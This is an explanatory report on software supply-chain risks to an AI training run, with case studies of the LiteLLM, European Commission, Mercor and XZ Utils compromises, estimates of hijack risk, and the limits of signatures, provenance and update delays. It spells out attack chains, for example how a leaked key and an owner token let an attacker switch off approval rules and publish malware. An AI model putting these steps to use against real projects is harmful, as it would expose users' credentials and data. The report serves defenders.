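The main objection to the argument is that the known attacks stole credentials, not datasets. Malik's figures partly support this objection. Where the attackers' behavior was known, 52.5 percent of incidents involved stolen credentials and 23.0 percent involved theft or leaks of other data, and some involved both. Credentials are also easier to steal automatically because they are small, useful at almost any company, and kept by programs in standard places, whereas every organisation stores its datasets differently.

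But a credential can be enough to get the dataset. A cloud access key includes a secret that a program uses to sign each request to the storage service. The service checks the signature and carries out the request if the key's owner has permission. Unless the customer has added restrictions, it accepts requests from anywhere. A thief with a stolen key that allows access to the hospital's folder can list the files and download them from another country. Encryption by the cloud operator does not prevent this, because the service decrypts files for every request it accepts. At 100 megabits a second, the hospital's 2 GB would take less than three minutes to download.

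A theft from the European Commission followed this route, according to CERT-EU. The Commission received the malicious version of the scanner Trivy through its normal software updates. On 19 March 2026 the attacker obtained a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts and began using it that day to look for more credentials. The attacker then created a new key for an existing user to avoid detection. The attacker stole 340 GB of data (about 92 GB compressed), including names, email addresses and the text of some emails. The Commission's security staff received their first alerts on 24 March, five days after the key was stolen. An extortion group published the data on 28 March.

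The data came from a platform for public websites, so this was not a theft of training data. But the hospital's notes could be in the same kind of storage, protected by the same kind of key. The objection therefore applies to what the malware was built to collect, but gives the hospital little assurance about what the thieves can do afterwards.

The attack on Mercor came closer to training data. Mercor hires experts to help train AI models, and its customers include OpenAI and Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The malicious LiteLLM versions affected Mercor in March 2026. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of its data, according to The Record, while Malik puts the theft at 4 TB. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that a sample examined by the news site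 TechCrunch included videos that appeared to show contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems.

Mercor (2026) gave a milder account, finding that the attack affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Mercor also described the effect on customers' data as limited, because many customers use their own platforms. Mercor has a reason to play down the damage, and Lapsus$ had a reason to exaggerate it. The theft of personal records is well established, since Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) informed the people affected, but it is still unclear how much training material the attackers took.

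### Why no theft from a training run is known

Such thefts may be rare, since attackers who want money have easier ways to get it. After another attack on LiteLLM in October 2026, the thieves tested stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use, according to Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026). Other attackers have mined cryptocurrency on hijacked Ray clusters. The largest verified loss in Malik's review was $8.5 million from cryptocurrency wallets.

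Thefts may also have gone unnoticed. The Commission's alerts included an unusual increase in network traffic, which a 2 GB download might not cause. The data stolen from the Commission became public because an extortion group released it, but someone who stole data for espionage would keep it secret. Malware can survive for months after a well-publicised attack. In March 2026 attackers hijacked axios, a JavaScript package for web requests, and Malik found their backdoor still active at a healthcare organisation in July. Hospitals in Europe and the United States have to report serious breaches of patient data, but they can't report breaches they haven't discovered.

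The lack of known cases is good evidence against many conspicuous thefts but weak evidence against a few quiet ones. Suppose 20 thefts had taken place, each with an even chance of becoming public. The chance that all 20 stayed secret would be 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If each had only a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, that chance would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent.

### Whether the owner can find out in time

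The public usually learns of a hijacked package within hours. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases and found that they stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. PyPI (2025) says it handled 66 percent of that year's malware reports within 4 hours and 92 percent within 24. PyPI's times start when someone files a report, which can be some time after the upload. For the malicious Telnyx versions of March 2026, PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 45 minutes after the upload and blocked them about two hours later.

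Malware can steal credentials within minutes, so a warning after three hours is too late to protect them. It may still come in time to protect the notes, if the developer replaces every stolen credential before the thief uses it. In the October attack on LiteLLM, developers had at most about four and a half hours between the upload of the malicious version and the first attempts to use stolen keys. The Commission had less than a day. The hospital would probably have even less time, because the warning would go first to its developer, who would have to recognise that the package was installed and work out which keys it could have read.

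Companies can also easily miss some credentials when replacing them. The October attack began with a key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May. Martin reports that the company noticed at the time and deleted the file containing it, but did not cancel the key.

### The chance that one of many packages is hijacked

Suppose the hospital's run depends on n packages, and each has a probability p of publishing a malicious version in a given year. If the packages are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

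P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that no package is compromised. An n of 300 would cover the 200 packages of the training run and another 100 for building, tracking and testing. If p is 0.1 percent, then P, the chance that at least one of the 300 is compromised, is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 percent.

| Yearly chance for one package (p) | Chance for at least one of 300 (P) |
|---|---|
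| 0.001% | 0.3% |
| 0.01% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 26% |
| 1% | 95% |

The result depends almost entirely on p, which nobody has measured for training software. It can be roughly estimated for NPM, where Sonatype counts 5.59 million packages. With 470 hijackings a year, p would be about 0.008 percent and P about 2.5 percent. But many of those packages are abandoned or spam, and Santos-Grueiro counted only packages with several earlier versions. If one package in ten qualified, p would be about 0.08 percent and P about 22 percent.

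The hospital's own figure could be higher, because attackers prefer popular packages and a training run uses many of them. It could also be lower, since most known attacks hit NPM and the hospital's packages come mainly from PyPI. An assumed p of 0.1 percent is plausible, but so is a tenth of that, so the hospital should not treat 26 percent as a measurement.

P is also the chance that a malicious version appears. The chance that the hospital installs it is lower and depends on when the developer updates.

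#### Why packages are not independent

Packages often share a maintainer, a build system or a publishing account, so one break-in can affect many of them. The NPM hijackings averaged 50 packages per incident. Suppose the hospital's 300 packages form 30 groups of ten, and an attacker who gets into a group infects all ten. If each group has a 0.1 percent chance of being breached each year, P falls from 26 percent to 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3 percent. The average number of infected packages stays the same because breaches are rarer but each one infects ten packages.

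Shared tools can also raise the risk for packages that have no maintainers in common. LiteLLM's build system used Trivy, so the theft of Trivy's credentials made an attack on LiteLLM far more likely. A package that attackers have already hijacked may also be easier to hijack again. After the first attack on ultralytics in 2024, attackers used a publishing token that nobody had revoked to upload two more malicious versions. Attackers also hijacked LiteLLM twice in 2026.

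These connections make p hard to estimate from past counts. The 1,654 hijackings came from only 33 separate events, and a few large worms account for much of the total. One new worm could change the yearly average considerably. The hospital would learn more from finding out which accounts and build systems its packages share than from calculating P more precisely.

### A patient attacker who wants one dataset

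Most of the attackers in these counts hijack whatever package they can, collect credentials from thousands of machines and look for something valuable afterwards. They hurry because so many people install the package that someone soon notices the attack. The hospital would be one victim among many, and the attackers might never look at its storage.

The 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include, shows that an attacker may be willing to work for years. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes. The project depended on one overstretched volunteer, and other accounts, possibly belonging to the same attacker, pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish releases. Two releases in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on certain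 Linux machines through their remote-login service.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in late March because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then the backdoored releases had reached mainly test and development versions of Linux. Jia Tan had earned a maintainer's trust over more than two years, much as the volunteer with the faster file reader might, and did not hijack anyone's account, although Sonatype describes the incident as the work of a compromised maintainer.

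If the backdoor had reached the operating systems of the hospital's rented servers, the attacker could have read the notes during training without stealing a cloud key. The XZ Utils attack is evidence that the attacker was patient, but not that they wanted a particular dataset, since the backdoor would have opened a vast number of machines. Other attackers have combined patience with espionage. According to Malik, a group called Lotus Blossom controlled the update system of the text editor Notepad++ for six months in 2025. Another group, OceanLotus, spread malware through PyPI packages and separately stayed inside a Vietnamese transport and construction company for nearly two years.

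An attacker who wanted only the hospital's notes could write malicious code that stays inactive on every other machine. Thousands of other users would then see no sign of the attack, and the quick public warnings that limited the LiteLLM attacks might never come.

The base-rate calculation assumes that attackers strike at random, so it does not cover this attacker, who chooses a target. Each of the 300 packages is another possible way in, and the attacker needs only one. If each attempt to take over a package had a 1 percent chance of success, someone who tried all 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of taking over at least one, though the attempts would be expensive and might attract attention.

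Few datasets are worth years of an attacker's work. Notes from an ordinary hospital may not be, unless its patients include politicians or intelligence officers, but the records of a large bank or a national health service could be. Keeping cloud keys away from the training job would stop most opportunists, but not a persistent attacker whose code runs inside the job, where the notes are already decrypted.

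## What signatures and build records prove

The hospital can use signatures and build records to check where a package came from, but not whether its code is safe. LiteLLM's own release process built, signed and published a malicious version on 21 October 2026, seven months after an earlier attack had led the project to rebuild that process. These checks still rule out many simpler attacks, provided the hospital's developer knows exactly what each check proves.

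### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 function gives every file one of 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and changing a single character in the file produces a completely different value. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given one. If a developer saves a package's hash today and a later download has the same hash, the two files are identical. The match doesn't show whether the original file was safe.

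The value of a hash check also depends on where the saved hash came from. Someone who breaks into a download site can replace both a file and the hash printed beside it, but cannot change a hash that the developer stored in a lockfile last month.

Hashes are especially useful for identifying which container image started, because a project can move a label such as "latest" from one image to another. Menow's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis* points out that finding "latest" in a settings file does not reveal which image started.

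Software makes a digital signature by combining a file's hash with a private key, which the signer keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. A valid signature proves that someone or something with access to the private key signed those exact bytes. In an automated release, a build system signs whatever it has just built.

The developer also needs the right public key. LiteLLM signs its container images, and its release notes, copied in *pypi litellm 1.87.3*, give two ways to get the key. The recommended way is to take it from a specific commit, a saved state of the source code with its own hash. The easier way is to take it from the release's label, which is safe only while the project's rules stop people from moving labels. An attacker who could override those rules might supply a new key and a matching signature.

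### Trusted publishing and provenance

Trusted publishing replaces stored upload passwords on PyPI. Maintainers tell PyPI which repository and which workflow (an automated series of build steps) may publish their package. When the workflow runs, the build service gives it a signed statement of its identity, which PyPI checks before issuing an upload token that expires after 15 minutes. A successful upload shows that the package was uploaded by the registered workflow, and a compromised tool such as Trivy has no permanent password to steal.

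Provenance is a record of which source code and build system produced a package. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a public specification for these records. Its first build level requires a record, and the second requires a hosted build service to sign it. The third also requires the service to keep the signing key away from the build steps, so that a malicious build cannot forge its own record.

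Provenance could have exposed the malicious version of PyTorch Lightning, because the attacker most likely uploaded it from another machine and could not have obtained a record signed by the project's build service. But someone has to compare the record with what they expected. A genuine record can name an unfamiliar repository, and a check of the signature alone will accept it.

### Parts lists and independent rebuilding

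A software bill of materials lists the components that a supplier declares are in a product. If the hospital had one for its container image, it could find out within minutes of a warning whether the image contained the malicious version of Lightning, even if that version had been installed as a dependency of another package. But the list may omit a file that nobody reported, and it can correctly name a malicious version that nobody yet knows is malicious.

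A build is reproducible if the same source and tools always produce exactly the same bytes. A second party can then compile the public source and compare the result's hash with that of the published package. If the hashes match, nobody added code between the source and the package, unless a fault in the shared tools affected both builds. A code reviewer's conclusions about the source then also apply to the published package.

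| Record | What it establishes | An attack it can stop | An attack it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | These are the same bytes as before | A server swaps a file after the developer saved its hash | The file was malicious when the developer saved its hash |
| Signature | This key signed these bytes | An outsider offers a fake image | A build system signs malware |
| Trusted publishing | This workflow uploaded the package | A thief uses an old upload password | An attacker takes control of the workflow |
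| SLSA provenance | This source and builder produced the package | An attacker builds the package on another machine | The recorded source contains malware |
| Bill of materials | The supplier declares these parts | A known malicious version arrives inside another package | An attacker adds an undeclared file |
| Reproducible build | This source produces these bytes | A build server inserts malware | A volunteer plants a flaw in the source |

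A bill of materials and provenance records stop an attack only if someone acts on them. An installer that doesn't check them will install a malicious package anyway.

### How LiteLLM 1.107.0 came out of the official release process

In March the attacker bypassed LiteLLM's release process and uploaded malicious packages directly to PyPI. The project then closed that route. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, it began releasing through a private repository and trusted publishing, signed its container images and fixed their labels, and let only an account tied to one laptop in the office publish. Dholakia and Jaff also planned to separate publishing from tests and security scans, and to use credentials that expire quickly. LiteLLM announced that it was adding SLSA provenance so that users could verify that a release came from the project.

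*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), a report by LiteLLM staff, gives the fullest account of what happened next. The key that the company accidentally published on 27 May and never cancelled was the master key to an internal installation of its Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents propose code changes. An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days later.

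The platform needed a GitHub token to submit the agents' changes. LiteLLM had given it a token with full owner rights over the company's GitHub organisation, when a limited account would have been enough. The attacker copied this token and gained control of every repository. Two-factor login gave no further protection because GitHub issues this kind of token after a two-factor login and does not require the second factor again before sensitive changes.

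The attacker used the owner's token to add workflows to internal repositories. These workflows sent out the secrets stored there, including the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. The attacker then proposed a change that would make the private release repository fetch its source code from somewhere else. The repository's approval rules blocked the proposal, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off and then made the change.

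Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the release process now took its source from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm, whose name differs from the real BerriAI/litellm by one hyphen. The approval from the office laptop should still have been an obstacle, but LiteLLM had relaxed that rule earlier the same week to publish fixes more often. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release. The attacker started it with one stolen token and approved it with another. A third account deleted the workflow records.

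Help Net Security also reports LiteLLM's first explanation, that the attacker probably got in through a recently patched vulnerability. Wang instead attributes the break-in to the uncancelled key and warns that some of the company's early updates were wrong.

The malicious package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that several security companies spotted it within six minutes, but LiteLLM learned of it only shortly before 13:00. The container images stayed available until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people with access to that registry. Wiz put downloads at about 49,000, according to Martin.

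The release added three files to the folder where Python keeps installed packages. One startup file launched a program that stole credentials. Another started a background program that looked up a server address on GitHub every hour, then downloaded code from that server and ran it. Researchers at Socket found the address file empty on the day of the attack, but the attacker could have added an address later. If LiteLLM had been installed alongside the hospital's training script, any code the background program downloaded could have read the decrypted notes.

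### What a check would have shown

Most checks a user could run would have passed. The package matched the hash published on PyPI, because PyPI calculates the hash from whatever it receives. The upload came from the project's real release process.

A user who checked the malicious image's signature on 21 October would presumably have seen it pass too, as it would for a legitimate image. LiteLLM says that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious release, and it did not replace its image-signing key until 23 October. According to its documentation, a successful check confirms that the signatures match the specified public key.

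A lockfile that already pinned an earlier version and its hash would have protected developers, because their installers would not have fetched 1.107.0. But a lockfile created during those two hours could have recorded the malicious version's hash, and the malware would then have passed the hash check in every later installation.

The container image's build records were more revealing because they listed Berri-AI/litellm as the source. A person could easily overlook the extra hyphen, but a program that accepted only BerriAI/litellm would have rejected the image.

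*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026), written for the security company SafeDep, has the most detailed comparison of the package with its source. The public label for version 1.107.0 pointed to a commit whose settings file listed the version as 1.108.0. SafeDep compared the hash of every file in the published source archive with the project's history. Except for five edited files, the archive matched a different commit, made almost two hours later.

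Four of the edits were harmless and also appear in LiteLLM's legitimate releases. The fifth added a line to the build settings that told the build tool to include a folder called "cook". The source archive left out the folder, so this line was the archive's only visible trace of the attack. The installable packages contained the three malicious files, and the file list inside each package named them. No public commit contained the line or the folder.

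An independent rebuild from the public source would therefore have lacked the three files, and a strict comparison would have flagged the difference. But it would also have flagged LiteLLM's legitimate releases, because the project routinely edited four files without recording the edits in its public source. Developers soon ignore a check that raises a false alarm with every release, so the comparison is useful only if a project publishes every change its release process makes.

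### Which further control would have stopped the attack

The simplest fix would have been to cancel the exposed key in May. Giving the Agent Platform a limited account would also have helped, because the attacker could then have used the stolen token to propose changes but not to switch off the rules.

The owner's account could override most of the controls that LiteLLM described as independent. Wang concedes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the office-laptop rule if the company had not already relaxed it. Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of getting past each of three independent approvals. The chance of getting past all three is 0.05³, or 0.0125 percent. If one owner's account can cancel all three, and the attacker has a 1 percent chance of stealing its token, the chance is at least 1 percent, 80 times as high.

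Since 15 November LiteLLM has used keyless signing, in which the build system gets a short-lived certificate for each release, so the project no longer stores a permanent signing key that could be stolen. This would probably not have stopped the October attack, because the attacker didn't need to steal the key. The real release process would have requested the certificate and signed the malware.

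Users could have blocked the malware by requiring that packages come from the right source repository or match a rebuild. Okta, a company that manages logins, made a related recommendation after the March attack, to use tools that build packages directly from source repositories. A hospital whose developer had built LiteLLM from the public source would not have received the three files.

A better-prepared attacker might have used an owner's token to put the malicious code into the real BerriAI/litellm repository. The source would then have been the expected one, and a rebuild would have matched. But source checks and rebuilds would have forced the attacker to make the code public, where reviewers and automated scanners could see it before release. Stopping the attack would still have depended on whether any of them examined the code.

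### Whether the records are worth having anyway

Defenders of these records can reply that the records limit the ways an attacker can get in and help investigators afterwards, though they were never meant to prove that code is safe. The LiteLLM case gives some support for both claims about their usefulness.

In March, stolen publishing credentials were enough to publish a malicious release. In October, the attacker needed an owner's token to switch off protections that had already blocked a quieter attempt. An attacker with only an ordinary engineer's token would probably have failed. Switching off the protections made the attack easier to notice, but this did not lead anyone to stop it. The attacker had an owner's rights for 11 days, and outside companies noticed the malicious release before LiteLLM did.

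The benefit to investigators is clearer. In an analysis dated the day of the attack, SafeDep could find the single added line because Git, which stores the project's source, keeps a hash of every file. The container's build records revealed the lookalike repository even though the attacker had deleted the workflow records. Investigators can rely most on records that the compromised project cannot erase, such as entries in a public log run by another organisation.

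The hospital could benefit from such records too, although they couldn't make its notes confidential again once someone had copied them. If its developer had saved the hash of every image that a training run used, a search after the October warning would take seconds. If the developer had saved only the label "latest", the hospital would have to suspect every copy downloaded during the 154 minutes when the label pointed to malware.

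### Records for the training stack

Almost everything that the hospital's run installs has a hash. Signed provenance is less common because it is usually optional. PyPI, for example, publishes a hash for every file but lets each project decide whether to supply provenance. PyPI's provenance also does not cover the packages that PyTorch offers on its own download site. Nobody outside NVIDIA can rebuild its closed-source components.

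| Component | What the developer can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Hash of each package | A rebuild needs NVIDIA's closed compiler |
| NCCL | Hash of the package, public source code | A rebuild needs the same compiler |
| Closed CUDA libraries | Hash of each package | No public source to rebuild from |
| Megatron-LM | Hash of the source commit | Its dependencies need their own records |
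| NVIDIA's container images | Hash of the image, signature where NVIDIA supplies one | The images include closed libraries |
| Open-weight model | Hash of each file, signature where the publisher supplies one | Repeating the training rarely gives the same bytes |

GPU software is hard to reproduce exactly, even when its source code is open. Compilers can write the date or a folder name into their output, and a build that runs many tasks at once may combine the pieces in a different order each time. These differences are harmless but still change the hash. Projects can remove them with effort, as some Linux projects have done.

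GPU packages are harder to verify by rebuilding. A single PyTorch package contains compiled code for several generations of chips, and rebuilding it requires the exact versions of the compiler and of every library that PyTorch was built against. Compiling can take hours on an ordinary machine. The compiler is also closed source, and if it inserted malicious code, it would do so in both the official and independent builds, so their hashes would still match.

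Some GPU code is generated only after training starts. Triton, the compiler that the fake torchtriton package imitated, generates GPU programs during the run to suit the chip and the size of the data. The driver can also translate stored code for the chip in use. The hospital can check the hashes of Triton and the driver, but no published hash covers the programs they generate on its rented servers.

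### What official guidance asks of buyers

In October 2025 Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency published guidance on AI supply chains for large organisations and governments (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025). The agency asks them to identify their suppliers and subcontractors, assess how those suppliers handle security, and put security requirements and shared responsibilities into contracts. For software, it recommends scanning for malware, checking hashes or signatures, testing, minimising access rights and keeping an up-to-date bill of materials. For hardware, it recommends accepting only signed drivers and firmware and checking the software that loads when a machine starts.

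According to the guidance's advice on datasets, which it also applies to models, hashes and signatures check a file only against its source and do not reveal changes made before publication. The same limit applies to LiteLLM 1.107.0, for which a hospital that had followed the software advice would have found a matching hash, a valid signature and an ordinary entry in the bill of materials. Of the measures on the list, malware scanning is the most likely to have helped, since several companies flagged the package within minutes, but only if the hospital's developer had waited for the result before installing it.

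The Australian Signals Directorate also suggests reproducible builds for AI models, in which publishers release the components and instructions so that users can create the model themselves and compare its hash with the publisher's. This rarely works for a large model, because GPUs may add numbers in a different order on each run and rounding makes the order matter. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Small differences spread through training, and one changed digit is enough to change the hash. The hospital can confirm that its copy of the open-weight model matches the publisher's, but repeating the training would be an expensive and unreliable way to confirm how the publisher made it.

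The Australian guidance is advisory, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is binding. It applies mainly to manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU. From 11 September 2026, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, or of a severe incident that affects its security. An incident that could put malicious code into the product counts as severe, so a hijacked release would qualify. Manufacturers must also inform affected users. The 24-hour limit is still longer than the four and a half hours the thieves took to start testing stolen keys in October.

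Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to take care when they include other people's components and keep a bill of materials that covers at least their direct dependencies. Many of the hospital's 200 packages are transitive dependencies, which this minimum doesn't cover. The Act excludes open-source software that nobody supplies commercially and places lighter duties on foundations that support such software. It does not require manufacturers to give customers the bill of materials, so a hospital that wants it must ask for it in the contract.

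## When to install updates

The hospital's developer should usually wait about a week before installing a new version of a Python package, so that others have time to examine it in case the release was hijacked. Fixes for shared GPU drivers and exposed network services should be installed as soon as they pass a short test, because attackers can read about published vulnerabilities too.

### Controlling which version the installer fetches

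Pinning means naming the exact version of a package to install instead of accepting the latest. Many projects don't do it. According to a count relayed by the programmer Willison, 2,337 packages depended on LiteLLM at the time of the March attack, and 88 percent of them had no pin that would have blocked the malicious versions.

Pinning only a version number does not fix which files get installed. PyPI used to accept new files for old releases, so an attacker with a stolen token could have added malware to a version that developers had used safely for years. Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected new files for releases more than 14 days old. A lockfile avoids the problem altogether because it also records the hash of every archive. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` does not create a lockfile, since it records only packages and their versions.

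A private mirror is an organisation's own store of approved packages, which its installers use in place of the public registry. A manager at the security company Black Duck recommends one in SC Media's *PyPI repositories targeted by malicious 'Chimera-Sandbox Extensions'*. The mirror helps only if someone decides what goes into it, because one that copies every new release automatically would also copy the malicious ones, and might keep supplying them after PyPI had removed them.

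A waiting period, or dependency cooldown, makes the installer ignore each new version until it reaches a chosen age. According to *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026), the three major Python installers now offer one: uv, pip (which accepts a number of days from version 26.1 onward) and Poetry (from version 2.4.0 onward). So do npm, pnpm, Yarn and Bun for JavaScript. Conda, which some developers use for scientific software, has only an open proposal, though its close relative Mamba added the feature in August 2026. To work out a version's age, the installer needs each file's upload time. PyPI supplies this, but the developer should check whether PyTorch's own download site does.

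Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits three days by default before proposing an update, but it proposes security fixes immediately. A mistake in its settings can remove the delay without warning. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that had written `default` instead of `default-days`, so Dependabot did not delay its updates.

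### The chance of installing a malicious release

LiteLLM 1.107.0 was on PyPI for 104 minutes. Suppose the hospital's developer uses LiteLLM without a lockfile and rebuilds the software environment from the latest versions every T minutes. If the malicious release appears at a random moment, then:

chance of installing it = 104 / T, or 1 if T is 104 or less

An environment rebuilt once in 30 days, at a random moment, has about a 0.24 percent chance of installing the release, which was available for 104 of those 43,200 minutes. With daily rebuilds, the chance is 7.2 percent. An automated test system that rebuilds every 72 minutes is certain to install the release, because at least one rebuild falls within the 104 minutes.

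With a seven-day wait, the chance is zero in all three cases, because PyPI removed the release more than six days before the installer would have accepted it. But if the hospital's cloud operator had applied the same rule to NVIDIA's driver fix of 19 May 2026, it would have left a publicly known flaw unpatched for seven more days.

William Woodruff, who popularised waiting periods before installing updates, examined ten attacks from 2024 and 2025 and found that eight had lasted less than a week. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports his estimate that waiting cuts exposure by 80 to 90 percent. That estimate applies to people who install updates automatically within hours of release. Someone who rebuilds once a month rarely installs an update during a short attack, so they gain less from waiting.

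For example, suppose eight attacks last three hours each and two last 30 days each. Without a wait, a monthly rebuild would pick up 2.03 of the ten on average, nearly all from the two long ones. A seven-day wait would reduce the number by about a quarter, to 1.53.

### Weighing the two risks

The hospital's expected loss from its update policy is the sum of a loss from malicious releases and a loss from flaws left open:

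expected yearly loss = M × L + n × r × w × L

M is the expected number of malicious releases that the job installs in a year, and it falls as the wait gets longer. L is the damage if the notes leak. In the second term, n is the number of serious flaws that suppliers fix each year, r is the daily chance that someone uses a given flaw against the hospital while the fix is waiting, and w is the wait in days. Either kind of attack can expose all the notes, so L is the same in both terms and does not affect the choice of w.

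The table compares installing updates immediately with waiting seven days. The assumptions for packages are 300 packages, each with a 0.1 percent yearly chance of publishing a malicious version that stays up for 104 minutes, and ten serious flaws a year, each with a 0.001 percent daily chance of attack. The assumptions for the driver are a 0.01 percent yearly chance of a malicious release that would reach the hospital and four serious flaws a year. Each driver flaw is assumed to have a daily chance of attack of 0.1 percent on a server shared with strangers and 0.001 percent on a server the hospital has to itself.

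| Software | Yearly chance of a leak, no wait | Yearly chance of a leak, seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Python packages, rebuilt daily | 2.2% | 0.07% |
| Python packages, rebuilt monthly | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Driver, shared server | 0.01% | 2.8% |
| Driver, hospital's own servers | 0.01% | 0.03% |

These inputs are guesses, especially the daily chances of attack, but the rows differ enough to be useful. The first term dominates for packages that a system installs often and automatically, and the second for software that strangers can attack. For the packages rebuilt daily, waiting is better unless the daily chance of attack on each flaw exceeds about 0.03 percent, which is 30 times the assumed figure.

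The formula also assumes that the developer would otherwise install every fix on the day it appears, which few developers do. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), which examined Java packages, found that projects mostly adopt fixes through routine updates rather than in response to a disclosure. Most of the delay came before anyone opened a request to update. A developer who takes two months to notice a fix would gain more from checking for security notices daily than from dropping a seven-day wait.

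Letting security fixes skip the wait, as Dependabot does, reduces the second term without giving up much of the first. An attacker could try to exploit this exemption by presenting malware as an urgent fix. Readers of Brockmeier's article disagreed about how serious this risk is. One pointed out that anybody can request a CVE number, and another replied that a CVE attracts the attention an attacker wants to avoid. Before installing an urgent fix, the developer could have a person or an AI agent read the differences between the old and new packages. This need not take long, because a security fix often changes only a few lines.

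### How quickly attackers use a published flaw

AI has made it cheaper to turn a published fix into an attack, which raises r. An attacker can compare the code before and after a fix to find the flaw and work out how to exploit systems that haven't updated. SafeBreach (2026) cites a September 2025 experiment in which an AI system called CVEGenie reproduced 51 percent of the known flaws it tried, at an average cost of $2.77 each. Current models are considerably stronger.

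In October 2026 attackers exploited PHP2Shell, a flaw in the programming language PHP, within hours of its fix, according to Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits*. They had been probing for it even earlier. LiteLLM now plans to distribute fixes for its most severe flaws privately before publishing them, because a public patch can give attackers with AI agents "an immediate blueprint". Until then, users outside the private group will be running software with a flaw they don't know about.

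| Source of the data | What it measured | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Mean time from disclosure to first attack | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2026 report) |
| Rapid7 | Median time from publication to CISA's list of exploited flaws | 8.5 days | 5 days (2025) |
| Rapid7 | Mean of the same | 61 days | 28.5 days (2025) |
| Zero Day Clock | Mean time from discovery to attack | Nearly a year (2021) | Just over a day (2026) |

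Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026) reports the Mandiant figures, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports Rapid7's, and OODA Loop's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* reports the Zero Day Clock's. The figures differ so much partly because they measure the time between different events. The mean can be negative because attackers use some flaws before a patch exists, and faster updating cannot prevent those attacks.

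None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. Mandiant's mean had already fallen from 63 days to below zero by 2024, before AI agents were good at writing exploits, so other causes must explain much of the drop. The figures also cover only flaws that attackers exploited, and most published flaws are never exploited. Still, Rapid7's median is five days, so if the hospital waited seven days to fix a flaw that attackers exploit, it would more likely than not still be waiting when the attacks began.

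Attackers of the training stack have so far mostly targeted network services such as Ray and MLflow. If exploits become easier to develop, attackers could also target the GPU driver, because someone who already has an account on a shared GPU server would no longer need much skill to exploit a driver flaw.

### What happens if everyone waits

A common objection to waiting periods is that they work only because other people don't wait. If everyone waited seven days, malware would go unnoticed for seven days and then infect everyone at once. The strength of this objection depends on who finds malicious releases.

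Automatic scanners flagged both the malicious LiteLLM release in October and the malicious PyTorch Lightning release. The security company Aisle caught the LiteLLM release 3 minutes and 14 seconds after publication, according to Lupa.cz's *Zatímco se řešily chyby v PHP, útočníci propašovali malware*. The package stayed on PyPI for more than an hour and a half after that. Waiting to install it would therefore have protected users even if everyone had waited, because PyPI would have had time to act on what the scanners had found. ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* reports that GMO Flatt Security, whose service holds back new PyPI packages for three days, says none of that service's users were harmed.

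The evidence from the March attack on LiteLLM is mixed. In carlana's thread on *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Woodruff counts it among the attacks that scanning companies detected. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* supports this, since the company's tools blocked the malicious versions for its customers within seconds. But FutureSearch noticed the attack because of a crash, and PyPI received 13 reports from users. Scanners would probably have gotten the package removed eventually, but ordinary users raised the alarm.

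Scanners can also miss easy cases. NPM now holds each new package for 5 to 15 minutes while it checks for malware. ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* describes how four packages containing a worm passed this check in September 2026, although the worm's file was identical to one that researchers had identified in May. Scanners also did not find the XZ Utils backdoor.

The objection is therefore strongest for attacks that scanners miss and users notice within days. If everyone waited before updating, these attacks would be discovered later, by about the length of the wait. A seven-day wait would have given little protection against a slow attack like the one on XZ Utils, which remained hidden for weeks. Attackers could also write malware that does nothing for its first eight days, though scanners would still have that time to find it in the code.

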